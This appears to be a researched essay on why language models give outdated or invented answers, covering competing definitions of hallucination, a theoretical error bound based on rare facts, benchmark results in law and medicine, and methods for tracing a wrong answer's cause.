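An answer key that holds only the current answer can also miss errors. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) describes a test in which eight models had to give both the current answer and the date it became true. Performance on the Wikipedia questions fell by an average of 21.7% when the dates were graded too. A model might name the right prime minister but give the wrong year for the appointment, and a benchmark that checks only the name would mark the answer correct.

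### Full Fact's 22 questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, scores timeliness separately from factuality. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its staff put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks, then marked repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed civic matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

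The staff used five criteria. Factuality covers whether the claims are accurate and whether the answer avoids hallucination. Timeliness covers whether the information is current and whether the model recognizes that its knowledge may be outdated. The other three are transparency, consistency and civic responsibility.

Many of the chatbots' answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive civic questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or failed to account for changes to a policy or figure. Full Fact warns that this has real consequences when the facts affect people's rights or entitlements. Several models also gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so even an up-to-date answer could be wrong for the person asking.

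The two criteria overlap, because an outdated benefit rate presented as current is also inaccurate. The second half of the timeliness criterion is more distinctive. Under that half, ChatGPT's reply about Kyiv would earn some credit for mentioning the date of its last update, while "Russia has not attacked Kyiv" would earn none.

Asking every day also helps to separate causes. If a model gives the old figure on Sunday and the new one on Monday, the knowledge cutoff can't be the whole explanation. Different search results or randomness in choosing tokens would be more likely reasons. Publishing a correction online doesn't guarantee that models will answer correctly. In a separate analysis of fake content and false claims, Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation both before and after it published articles about them.

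### The case for each verdict

The argument for calling an outdated answer a hallucination is that it makes a false claim about the present. Someone who relies on an old tax rate pays the wrong amount, even though the rate was once correct. Li and colleagues accordingly include the category "outdatedness hallucination".

On the other hand, the model hasn't made anything up. A 2015 atlas that shows Vietnam with 63 provinces is outdated, but we wouldn't call that a hallucination. Bang and colleagues similarly say that an answer consistent with the training data isn't a hallucination, as in the Tokyo Olympics example.

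The comparison has a weakness, because an atlas has its publication date printed inside. It seems fairer to read a chatbot's undated answer as a claim about now. One could argue that the answer carries an unspoken "as of my knowledge cutoff", so that the undated reply about Kyiv means the same as the dated one and is true. But readers can only supply the missing date if they can find out what it is. Grok-4 misstated its own cutoff by a year, and RedPajama's weights matched a version of Wikipedia almost four years older than the newest copy in its training data. Many chatbots also search the web, which gives users good reason to expect current information.

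A model should include a warning when the fact is of a kind that has probably changed since its training data ended. Dating every fact would be absurd. "As of September 2021, Paris was the capital of France" might suggest that the capital has since changed. On this view, the fault in an outdated answer is mostly the missing warning, which makes the error a form of overconfidence.

Whether an outdated answer counts as a hallucination also depends on whether the fact changed before or after the training data's cutoff date. In this table, the snapshot is a record of the world on that date, used as the reference.

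| Answer | False today | False in the snapshot | Hallucination for Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old fact, with its date | no | no | no |
| Old fact, no date, changed after training | yes | no | no |
| Old fact, no date, changed before training ended | yes | yes | no |
| Invented event from after training | yes | can't be settled | yes |

The third row describes the Vietnamese results. The models that named the old province even though they had learned of the reform gave answers that were already false when their training ended. Bang and colleagues' rule still doesn't count these answers as hallucinations, because it only requires *some* of the training data to support an answer, and plenty of old pages do. Their argument is much stronger for the second row, where the model had no chance to learn the new fact.

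The last row is a reason not to use the snapshot as the reference. A record that ends in 2023 can't confirm or refute a claim about 2024, and under Liu and colleagues' formal rule only false claims are hallucinations. Neither inventing a shooting nor naming an outdated chief executive would therefore count as a hallucination when checked against the snapshot, though both would when checked against today's world. Bang and colleagues' definition is the only one of the three that distinguishes the two errors, because it also counts claims that the training data don't support.

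Adding search changes the verdict again. Suppose the software retrieves a page with the new tax rate, but the model still gives the old rate from its weights. The answer now contradicts the input, so even Bang and colleagues would call it an intrinsic hallucination. If the software retrieves only an old page, the same answer is faithful to the input, and they would not call it one. If it retrieves both pages, a judge has to decide which page the answer should follow before grading it.

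## Is missing specialist knowledge a separate problem?

A model that has too little knowledge of a specialist field may give an answer that was never true, unlike an outdated answer, which was once true. In an example from a survey by Cunxiang Wang and colleagues, three models were asked who runs the Italian insurer Assicurazioni Generali. BloombergGPT, which a financial data company built for finance, correctly named Philippe Donnet. GPT-NeoX, a general model, gave the wrong names Antonio De Lorenzo, Simone Gambarini and Enrico Zanetti. FLAN-T5-XXL, also a general model, gave two other wrong names and an empty reply. Wang and colleagues attribute the errors to "domain knowledge deficit".

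Missing specialist knowledge may be a separate problem. General training text leaves out much of what lawyers, doctors and bankers know, so developers would have to supply it field by field. But the problem may instead be the ordinary one of rare facts, many of which happen to belong to specialist fields. On that view, a model gets both Generali's chief executive and the mayor of a small town wrong because its training text rarely mentions either.

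The Generali example fits the second view better than its label suggests. Anyone could answer the question after reading one news report, without financial expertise. Financial text just mentions Donnet more often than general text does. BloombergGPT was also the largest of the three models, so its financial training may not be the only reason it answered correctly.

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* treats missing domain knowledge as a separate cause of error and attributes it to developers training models mainly on broad, public text. That explanation also relies on rarity, since specialist knowledge is rare in such text.

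### Producing an answer and judging one

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain mathematically why rare facts lead to false answers. A revised version appeared in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They use "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood that a model states with too much confidence, but their mathematics covers errors in general. They divide all plausible texts into valid ones, $\mathcal{V}$, and errors, $\mathcal{E}$. "I don't know" counts as valid. The error rate, err, is the probability that the model's output belongs to $\mathcal{E}$.

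The proof compares writing a valid text with the easier task of recognizing one. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training data and half of them random errors. Any language model can sort the pile, because it gives each statement a probability. The software labels a statement valid if that probability is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors, and labels it an error otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

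$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures poor calibration as the gap between how often the model's output clears the threshold and how often real training text does. When errors greatly outnumber valid texts and $\delta$ is small, a model's error rate is at least about twice its sorting error rate. In that case, a model that sorts no better than a coin toss, getting half the pile wrong, would produce almost nothing but errors.

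This is because both kinds of sorting mistake affect what the model writes. If a false statement clears the threshold, the model gives it a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. If many true statements fall below the threshold, a calibrated model still has to give low-probability statements as much total probability as they have in real text. Most of that probability goes to falsehoods, because far more of these statements are false than true.

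Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small because, if the model's outputs were above the threshold too often or too rarely, training could improve its predictions just by scaling the probabilities of those outputs down or up.

Models rarely make spelling errors because spelling follows patterns that make the errors easy to recognize. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a person or model that has never come across someone's date of birth can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

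### The singleton rate

Kalai and colleagues call facts of this kind arbitrary. In their model of them, each question $c$ has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list of possible ones, so knowing the answers to other questions doesn't help. A question is a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once. The singleton rate is

$$\text{sr} = \frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{N},$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of singletons and $N$ is the number of training examples. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, any model trained on those examples satisfies

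$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Here $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has. The term with $N$ allows for chance variation in which examples ended up in the training data.

Suppose that a fifth of the training examples about birthdays are singletons, that each birthday has 364 wrong answers, that there are 100 million examples, and that the model is perfectly calibrated, so $\delta = 0$. Then

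$$\text{err} \ge 0.20 - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln 10^8}{\sqrt{10^8}} \approx 0.20 - 0.0055 - 0.0146 \approx 0.18.$$

At least 18% of the model's responses would be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, with these figures, some calibrated model can keep its error rate below 20.1%, so 18% is close to the lowest rate a calibrated model could achieve.

The errors need not concern the facts that appear only once in the training data. To prove the ceiling, the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a model that memorizes every fact in its training data, including singletons, and makes mistakes only about facts that the data leave out. Singletons matter because they indicate how much is missing, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen most of the species on their list only once can expect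 to see many new ones. According to the supplement's formula, the singleton rate in 100 million examples is within about 0.11 percentage points of the true share of unanswered questions, again with 99% probability.

So for arbitrary facts, coverage and rarity are hardly competing explanations, because the singleton rate measures coverage by counting rare facts, whether they concern insurers or villages. If specialist knowledge consisted only of such facts, there would be little reason to treat it as a separate problem.

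### How far the bound reaches

The floor depends on calibration. Base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training, are typically calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reject the conclusion that every system must hallucinate. A program that answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and responds "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Its $\delta$ in the formula is large. Post-training can make a model behave more like this program, although the usual grading discourages it.

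They also assume that the training data contain no errors. Real data do contain errors, which would probably raise the model's error rate. If everything in the training data is true, the data can't support a false statement, so the bound applies whether a hallucination is defined as a falsehood or, roughly as Bang and colleagues define it, as a departure from the training data. With real data, a statement can be false and still match the training data, as when a model repeats the common belief that Sydney is Australia's capital.

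For small specialties, the formula may give no floor. If we applied it to a field with only 100,000 training examples, the term with $N$ would be about 33%, more than enough to cancel a singleton rate of 20%. The theorem then couldn't show that models are unreliable in that field, though they still might be.

Kalai and colleagues point out that models are notorious for making up references, which rarity doesn't seem to explain. Authors list their publications on web pages and CVs, and other people cite them, so few references should be singletons. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the errors may occur because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The singleton rate sets only a minimum error rate, and a model can do much worse on facts it has seen many times.

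### Rare facts in real models

Experiments had linked rarity to error before anyone proved a theorem about it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from about 25% on questions with around ten such documents to over 55% on questions with around 10,000. When they trained a smaller model without some of those documents, it did worse on the corresponding questions. This makes it much harder to argue that models get rare facts wrong only because those facts are difficult in some other way.

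In 2023 Mallen and colleagues tested language models on some 14,000 questions about people, places and works, using Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. Larger models did better on popular subjects but hardly improved on obscure ones. Retrieval helped a great deal with obscure subjects, but could make answers about popular ones worse by bringing in misleading pages.

Current models know far more than these older ones, but the two results still give a useful way to examine specialist errors. If these errors come from rare facts, retrieval should reduce them much more than using a larger model does.

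### Law

Dahl and colleagues tested this kind of knowledge in law in a 2024 study, *Large Legal Fictions*. They asked models questions with checkable answers about randomly sampled US federal court cases, such as which court decided a case and who wrote the opinion. GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88% of the time. The models did better on Supreme Court cases than on cases from the district courts, the lowest level of the federal system, and better on prominent cases than on obscure ones.

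The rarity view predicts this. Thousands of pages discuss a famous Supreme Court ruling, while a district court ruling may appear only in a legal database. Judges' names are also about as arbitrary as birthdays.

The rarity view explains the results of one of Dahl and colleagues' harder tasks less well. When they asked whether one case agreed with another as precedent, most of the models did little better than chance. Text comparing two particular cases is rarer than text about either of them, as a defender of the rarity view could point out, but lawyers usually answer such a question by reading both rulings and working it out rather than by remembering a comparison.

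Some specialist questions depend on widely available knowledge. In a bar exam question from HalluHard, a 2026 benchmark, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse. The question asks whether a witness may testify that, the night before the crime, the mechanic spoke of going to visit his mother in a city 1,000 miles away. Under the usual American rules, the testimony is admissible because the ban on hearsay has an exception for statements about present intentions. Evidence textbooks cover this exception, but a model could recite it correctly and still fail to notice that it applies.

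In everyday use "hearsay" means a rumor, but in law it covers an out-of-court statement offered as evidence that it is true, even if the witness heard it directly and remembers every word. General training text contains plenty of both uses, so the common everyday meaning could mislead a model even though the legal one isn't rare.

The right answer may also depend on where the user is. Someone owed money under an ordinary contract generally has six years to sue in England but five in Scotland. A model that tells a Scottish user "six years" has given a common fact about the wrong country. Full Fact found similar errors in answers about the nations of the UK. The error resembles an outdated answer, but the claim is true in another place rather than at another time. More text about English law wouldn't help and might make the error more likely. The model would do better to ask where the user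 lives.

### Medicine

Medical studies often use a general definition of hallucination. For instance, Lu, Liu and colleagues, who built a benchmark of medical dialogues and case reports, define it as plausible but factually incorrect information. Such a definition doesn't separate a model that lacks a medical fact from one that has the fact and misuses it.

A 2025 study by Omar and colleagues in Communications Medicine tested a different failure, which is building on false information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 300 short case descriptions, each containing one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or a disease that doesn't exist. The six models tested accepted and built on the invented detail in 66% of cases on average. This fell to 44% when the prompt told them to rely only on clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty. For GPT-4o, the best of the six,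 the rate fell from 53% to 23%.

The instruction contained no medical facts, so missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The models must often have had enough information to doubt the invented disease, but didn't use it until someone told them to be careful. Even with the warning, the average model accepted nearly half of the inventions. Better medical training might help with those, since a model with good knowledge of real diseases is more likely to notice a fake one.

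Doctors don't normally invent diseases in their notes, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models mislead them in practice. But a misspelled test or a wrong entry in a patient's record could have a similar effect.

### HalluHard

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compares several specialist fields within one benchmark. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model continues each conversation with two follow-up questions. The models being tested must support their factual claims with citations.

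Fan and colleagues define hallucination as output that neither the model's parametric knowledge nor the documents in its context support. They exclude reasoning errors, retrieval errors and outdated training data. Their definition is close to Bang and colleagues', but they check claims against the model's own citations instead of Wikipedia. The judge searches the web, reads the cited source in full where it can, and marks a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it.

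Under this method, the model's statements no longer have to match an encyclopedia, but a true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. The rates below are therefore higher than the share of false statements would be. The judge's verdicts on whether sources supported claims matched those of human annotators 87.9% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Both figures come from only about 120 claims, all about research papers.

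For law, research and medicine, the table gives the percentage of sampled claims that were hallucinations. For coding, it gives the percentage of responses with at least one made-up package, import or function call.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.1 | 92.9 | 95.7 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
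| GPT-5.2 | 46.4 | 79.4 | 72.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning and search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |

Opus 4.5's hallucination rate across the four fields averaged 60.0% without search and 30.2% with it, the best result in the paper. The average is a little odd because it mixes rates measured per claim with rates measured per response. Newer models have replaced all the ones tested.

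The same remedies worked differently in different fields. Moving from Haiku to the much stronger Opus cut the rate by 22 points in law but only 10 in medicine. Adding search to Opus cut it by 12 points in law and 56 in medicine. With GPT-5.2, search made no clear difference in law (the small rise could easily be chance) but helped substantially in research and medicine. Mallen and colleagues found the same pattern with popular and obscure subjects. The pattern suggests that the errors in medicine and research were mostly about rare details that a model could look up, while many of those in law had another source.

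The questions themselves probably explain much of this. Many of the legal ones, like the one about the mechanic, apply well-known doctrine to a set of facts, while the medical ones come from particular guidelines published before 2023. One medical question asks about protein kinase inhibitors, a major class of cancer drugs that is widely written about. But a model that cites a guideline has to state what that guideline recommends, and this may appear in very few places even when the subject is common. A benchmark that asked about obscure court rulings and famous drugs could well reverse the order of the two fields.

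Extended reasoning has a less consistent effect. It reduced GPT-5.2's rate by 13 points in law but barely changed it in medicine, while it helped the older GPT-5 more in medicine (9 points) than in law (6). The GPT-5.2 result would make sense if the legal questions depended more on reasoning, but the GPT-5 result doesn't fit that explanation. More reasoning wasn't always better either. In law, GPT-5.2's rate was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Fan and colleagues note that stronger reasoning tends to produce longer answers with more claims, which gives a model more chances to make errors.

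On the research questions they also separated two kinds of failure, which can both affect the same claim.

| Model | Cited source wrong or missing | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| The same, with search | 6.4 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| The same, with search | 7.0 | 29.5 |

Even without search, the models were much better at naming a real paper than at describing its contents. Fan and colleagues think this is also due to rarity, because titles appear all over the web while the details appear only in the full text. Search mostly fixed the problem with titles but helped less with contents, partly because the models couldn't open PDFs from the search results. Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT cited more research papers, so some of Claude's advantage may come from using sources that are easier to read.

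### Obscure things and invented things

High hallucination rates on HalluHard could mean that models make things up freely, or just that precise questions about obscure material are hard. Fan and colleagues ran a separate test of 350 short questions to find out which. Some asked about real but little-known items, such as research papers with fewer than 50 citations and works by minor artists in local galleries. Others used the same wording to ask about papers and artworks that don't exist.

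The models tended to give wrong answers about the obscure items and to abstain on the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title has no consistent trace in the training data and so prompts no particular answer, while an obscure one has a faint trace, enough to prompt a guess. If so, models can be more likely to give wrong answers about a subject with a little training text than about one with none. This would also explain why models accepted the invented diseases in the study by Omar and colleagues much more often. Those diseases appeared in realistic case notes, and the models had to interpret the case rather than say whether the disease existed.

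Fan and colleagues conclude from the short questions that hallucination doesn't seem to depend on the domain. This supports the rarity view, but the questions covered art, geography, history, research and science, not law or medicine. Short questions about single facts also leave little room for the mistakes in reasoning, terminology and jurisdiction that make specialist work different.

Those mistakes also fare differently under the competing definitions of hallucination. The table applies three of them to examples from this field.

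| Specialist error | Huang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unsupported name for Generali's chief executive | yes | yes | yes |
| The English time limit for suing, given to a Scottish user | yes | no | no, if the model cites English law correctly |
| The hearsay rule, stated correctly but applied wrongly | yes | probably | no |

Only the first error, about a rare fact, counts as a hallucination under all three definitions. On a benchmark built on the definition by Fan and colleagues, a model could have a low hallucination rate in law even if it regularly applied the wrong country's rules or misapplied the right ones. A lawyer choosing a model would need a separate test for those two errors.

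## Can the cause of a wrong answer be identified?

Suppose a lawyer asks a language model whether US courts must still defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Courts had to do so for forty years under a rule called Chevron deference, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case. The Supreme Court ended that rule on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024).

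The model's training data end before that day, and it can't search the web. It might give any of these answers:

- "Yes."
- "No. The Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Dunmore Mills v. EPA* (2022)." No such case exists.
- "I don't know."
- "Courts give an agency's view as much weight as its power to persuade deserves." This accurately describes a different doctrine, from the 1944 case *Skidmore v. Swift*.

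The last four columns of the table show whether each answer is a hallucination under the definitions already described.

| Answer | False today? | Huang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues, world today | The same, snapshot of June 27, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| "No", with the invented case | in part | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "I don't know" | no | no | no | no | no |
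| The Skidmore doctrine | no | perhaps | no | no | no |

The Skidmore answer gets a "perhaps" because it doesn't address the question, and Huang and colleagues could treat that as a departure from the user's instructions. The answer with the invented case reaches the right conclusion, so a benchmark that graded only "yes" or "no" would mark it correct and give the other three answers no credit.

The answer "yes" is false because the Supreme Court has overruled Chevron. It is also outdated, because it used to be correct, at least for the lower courts, which were still bound by the precedent even though the Supreme Court itself had not deferred to an agency under it since 2016. It is a specialist error because the question belongs to administrative law. It is also faithful to the training data, because the rule appears in forty years of legal writing. More than 18,000 federal court opinions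 had cited Chevron, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, so the rarity of the subject can't explain the mistake.

None of these descriptions is a cause. We know the cause here only because the example specifies when the training data end. Someone who saw only the answer "yes" could not tell whether the model had never learned of the ruling, had learned of it but still produced the old rule, had guessed, or had relied on an old page returned by a search.

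### Old truths and dated questions

The simplest test is whether the answer was ever true, which requires only a dated record of the facts. "Yes" was true until June 2024, but no court ever decided the invented case. The test therefore identifies outdated answers, but it is little help in explaining why a model gave one. A model that chose between "yes" and "no" at random would give the outdated answer half the time. It would be less likely to guess the outdated answer to an open question, such as what standard courts apply to an agency's reading of a statute. An old cutoff may also be the cause of an answer that was never true, because models without recent information also make things up.

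Another test is to add a date to the question, as in "As of December 2026, must courts still defer?" If the model then answers "no" and names *Loper Bright*, its weights probably already contained the ruling. The models that named Vietnam's new provinces only when the question included a date did the same. If the answer is still "yes", the model may never have learned of the ruling, or the date may not have been enough for the model to recall it.

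Even a correct "no" can mislead, because the model could have guessed it. A recent date in the question hints that something has changed. The Court also heard arguments in *Loper Bright* on January 17, 2024, so a model with training data up to that spring could name the case and guess the result from commentary. It would be better to ask for a detail that was hard to predict, such as the exact date of the decision.

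Specifying a date doesn't reliably restrict a model to earlier information either. *TEMPO* (2026) is about backtesting, in which researchers test a model's forecasts on events that have already happened. In one example, about a Supreme Court case involving the Social Security Administration, a model that had only a hint about the date relied mainly on three later events in the case and gave less weight to the earlier precedents. A model asked for the law "as of January 2024" might similarly draw on later developments. If it answers "yes" for January 2024 and "no" for December 2026, and cites the right case, it has very likely learned both rules, but a less clear pair of answers is hard to interpret.

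### Supplying the ruling

If we paste the *Loper Bright* opinion into the prompt and the model then answers correctly, we still don't know why its earlier answer was wrong. The opinion would help both a model that had never learned of the ruling and one that had learned of it but hadn't recalled it.

A wrong answer is more informative when the model had the necessary text and misused it. *Loper Bright* is easy to misuse in this way. In that case, the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference but left standing earlier decisions that had relied on it, including the Clean Air Act holding in *Chevron* itself. A model could correctly report that the Court overruled *Chevron* and then wrongly conclude that the Clean Air Act holding was no longer valid. Newer training data wouldn't necessarily prevent that mistake.

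Mistakes of this kind are common when models summarize. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 10,923 prompts covering nine tasks. Of the 100 unsupported statements they examined in news summaries by the better models, 83% came from mishandling the article and 17% from adding outside information. The models are now old, but the result shows that supplying a document doesn't guarantee an accurate answer.

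### Asking the same question many times

A model that has learned a fact well should usually repeat it, while invented details, such as the wrong target for sotorasib, tend to vary. We therefore expect "yes" to be fairly stable and the name of the invented case to change from one attempt to the next. Comparing repeated answers helps to separate an old fact from an invention, but it doesn't help to separate an old fact from a current one, because a model can repeat both consistently.

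Answers can also vary because the question is unclear. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a model's lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data, as when a prompt has several valid answers. "US courts", for example, could include state courts, which have their own rules for state agencies. One way to separate the two is to clarify the question and see how much less the answers vary. According to the survey, many current methods don't make the distinction.

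Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 ways of estimating uncertainty, including repeated sampling. They scored each estimator by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They then ranked the estimators on each task and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

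With the model held fixed, the average agreement between rankings on different tasks was only 0.09 to 0.13. With the task held fixed, agreement between models was higher but uneven:

| Task | What counted as a bad answer | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|
| LongWiki | Too few supported claims in a long answer | 0.71 |
| PreciseWikiQA | A wrong short answer | 0.66 |
| RAGTruth | A statement that the supplied text doesn't support | 0.34 |
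| NonExistentRefusal | Accepting an invented thing as real | 0.30 |

An estimator that is good at detecting wrong short answers may therefore be poor at detecting departures from a document. On RAGTruth, the number of tokens in an answer predicted hallucination in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with a score of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the best uncertainty estimator. The share of answers with at least one unsupported statement rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest.

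None of the four tasks was designed to test outdated answers, so the study doesn't measure how well uncertainty would flag the outdated "yes". Uncertainty would probably be a poor signal here, since so much of the training text supports the old rule.

### Searching the training text

A more direct test is to look for the answer in the training data. Ravichander and colleagues use this test to sort hallucinations into types. They define hallucinations broadly, as statements that conflict with established knowledge or with the supplied context. The examples in the last column apply these types to Chevron.

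| Type | What the training data contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The correct fact | "Yes", from a model whose data include *Loper Bright* |
| B | An incorrect fact, or a fact taken out of context | "Yes", from a model whose data end in early 2024 |
| C | Neither | The invented case, from a model with no relevant text |

An error can be both type A and type B. The answer "Yes" would be an example if the data included both the new ruling and the older opinions. The scheme has no separate type for facts that used to be true, so the old rule has to count as an incorrect fact.

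The results differed sharply between tasks. When models wrote programs that relied on nonexistent software packages, Ravichander and colleagues found many of the invented names in training data or similar text. They found 28 of 73 names (38%) for OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and 21 of 29 (72%) for Llama 3 70B. OLMo was the only model in this comparison with public training data, so for the others they searched public collections of web text that might resemble the real data. OLMo's figure is therefore the most trustworthy, and it is also the lowest.

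The researchers read some of the matching documents to see where the names came from. Some belonged to files within a programmer's own project, and some to functions inside other packages. Others belonged to deprecated packages, which makes those errors much like outdated answers. A match can also be meaningless, as with the invented package "container", whose name is a word that any large collection of text includes.

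When models named the wrong college for a US senator, by contrast, the correct one was often in the text searched. In a third task, models described meetings between people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. The names in each pair seldom appeared in the same document, so the models probably hadn't copied the meetings from anywhere. Ravichander and colleagues still counted such an error as type A if the training data gave both people's dates, though the model would have had to work out from them that the meeting was impossible.

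*OLMoTrace* (Jiacheng Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this kind of search for individual answers. It compares an OLMo answer with the model's full training data, some 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, in about four and a half seconds. The search is fast because the software has already sorted every possible starting point in the data alphabetically. For each position in the answer, the tool finds the longest passage that appears word for word in the data. It then keeps the longest and most distinctive passages and displays up to ten documents for each.

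The tool is useful for checking where a phrase may have come from, but Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the documents it finds as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. With Chevron, for example, the words "courts must defer to the agency" could match an opinion that applies the rule, an article that attacks it, or a report that the Court has abolished it. If the answer were only the word "yes", the tool couldn't trace it at all.

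Exact matching also misses text that a model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables and functions. The tool did well on fragments of seven tokens, but on fragments longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points below another method on a measure of how high the true source ranked in the results. Each changed name broke the passage into short pieces that many documents shared. A legal explanation in the model's own words would probably cause similar trouble.

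Finding matching text in the training data doesn't show that it caused the wrong answer. Influence functions give better evidence by estimating how much each training example affected an output, but they require too much computation for trillions of tokens. The strongest test would be to retrain the model without those documents. Kandpal and colleagues did this with a small model to study rare facts, but it would be extremely expensive for a large one.

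### Ignorance and failed recall

Researchers can also test what a model has learned by changing how they ask. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three small open models each trivia question six times in a neutral format. They classified a model as lacking the knowledge if it never answered correctly and as having it if it was right all six times. They excluded questions that a model got right only some of the time. For the questions it always got right, they then changed the prompt to see whether it would still answer correctly.

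The models gave wrong answers to 4% to 24% of the questions they knew under the new prompts. The highest rates came from prompts that included other questions with wrong answers. Even a request for entirely factual and precise answers produced errors on 4% to 12% of known questions. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

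Simhi and colleagues then added an instruction to be factual regardless of any issues in the text. It corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on questions whose answers the model knew, but only about 1% to 3% of those where it lacked the knowledge. This is a better diagnostic test than supplying a document, because the instruction contains no facts that the model could have been missing. However, the request to be factual may not have caused many of the corrections. Other wordings worked just as well, and a nearly identical request had caused some of the original errors. Since the researchers had selected questions that failed under one prompt, almost any change of wording might have corrected some of the answers.

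Six wrong answers also don't prove that a model lacks a fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use a more generous test. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. The model had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. For each question $q$, they collected eight responses and calculated the share $g(q)$ of gradable ones that were correct. A model has *encoded* a fact $f$ if

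$$g(q) > 0.5 \quad \text{for at least one } q \in \mathcal{E}_f,$$

where $\mathcal{E}_f$ is the pair of tasks based on the original passage. It *knows* the fact if

$$g(q) > 0.5 \quad \text{for every } q \in Q_f,$$

where $Q_f$ contains four ordinary questions without the passage, two in each direction. One direction might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and the other which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

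By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but the leading models couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them without extended reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but didn't know directly. Obscure facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be encoded than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. So for facts in Wikipedia, rarity seems to hinder recall more than learning. This doesn't contradict the rarity bound, which concerns facts missing from the training data.

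The method sets a strict standard for knowing a fact, since a model that can answer in only one direction fails it. But the method needs no access to weights or training data, so anyone can apply it to a closed model.

The test would need some adaptation for Chevron, because Calderon and colleagues deliberately excluded facts that change. We could give the model the start of a news report from June 28, 2024, and ask it to continue. A hard-to-guess detail would be a better test than the outcome, since the Court could only keep, limit or end the rule, and the report's opening would probably give the result away. If the model completed the report correctly but answered "yes" to the lawyer, it would have learned about the ruling but failed to use that knowledge.

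### Signals inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for signs of missing knowledge before the model answers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of them active at once. They asked small Gemma models about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong.

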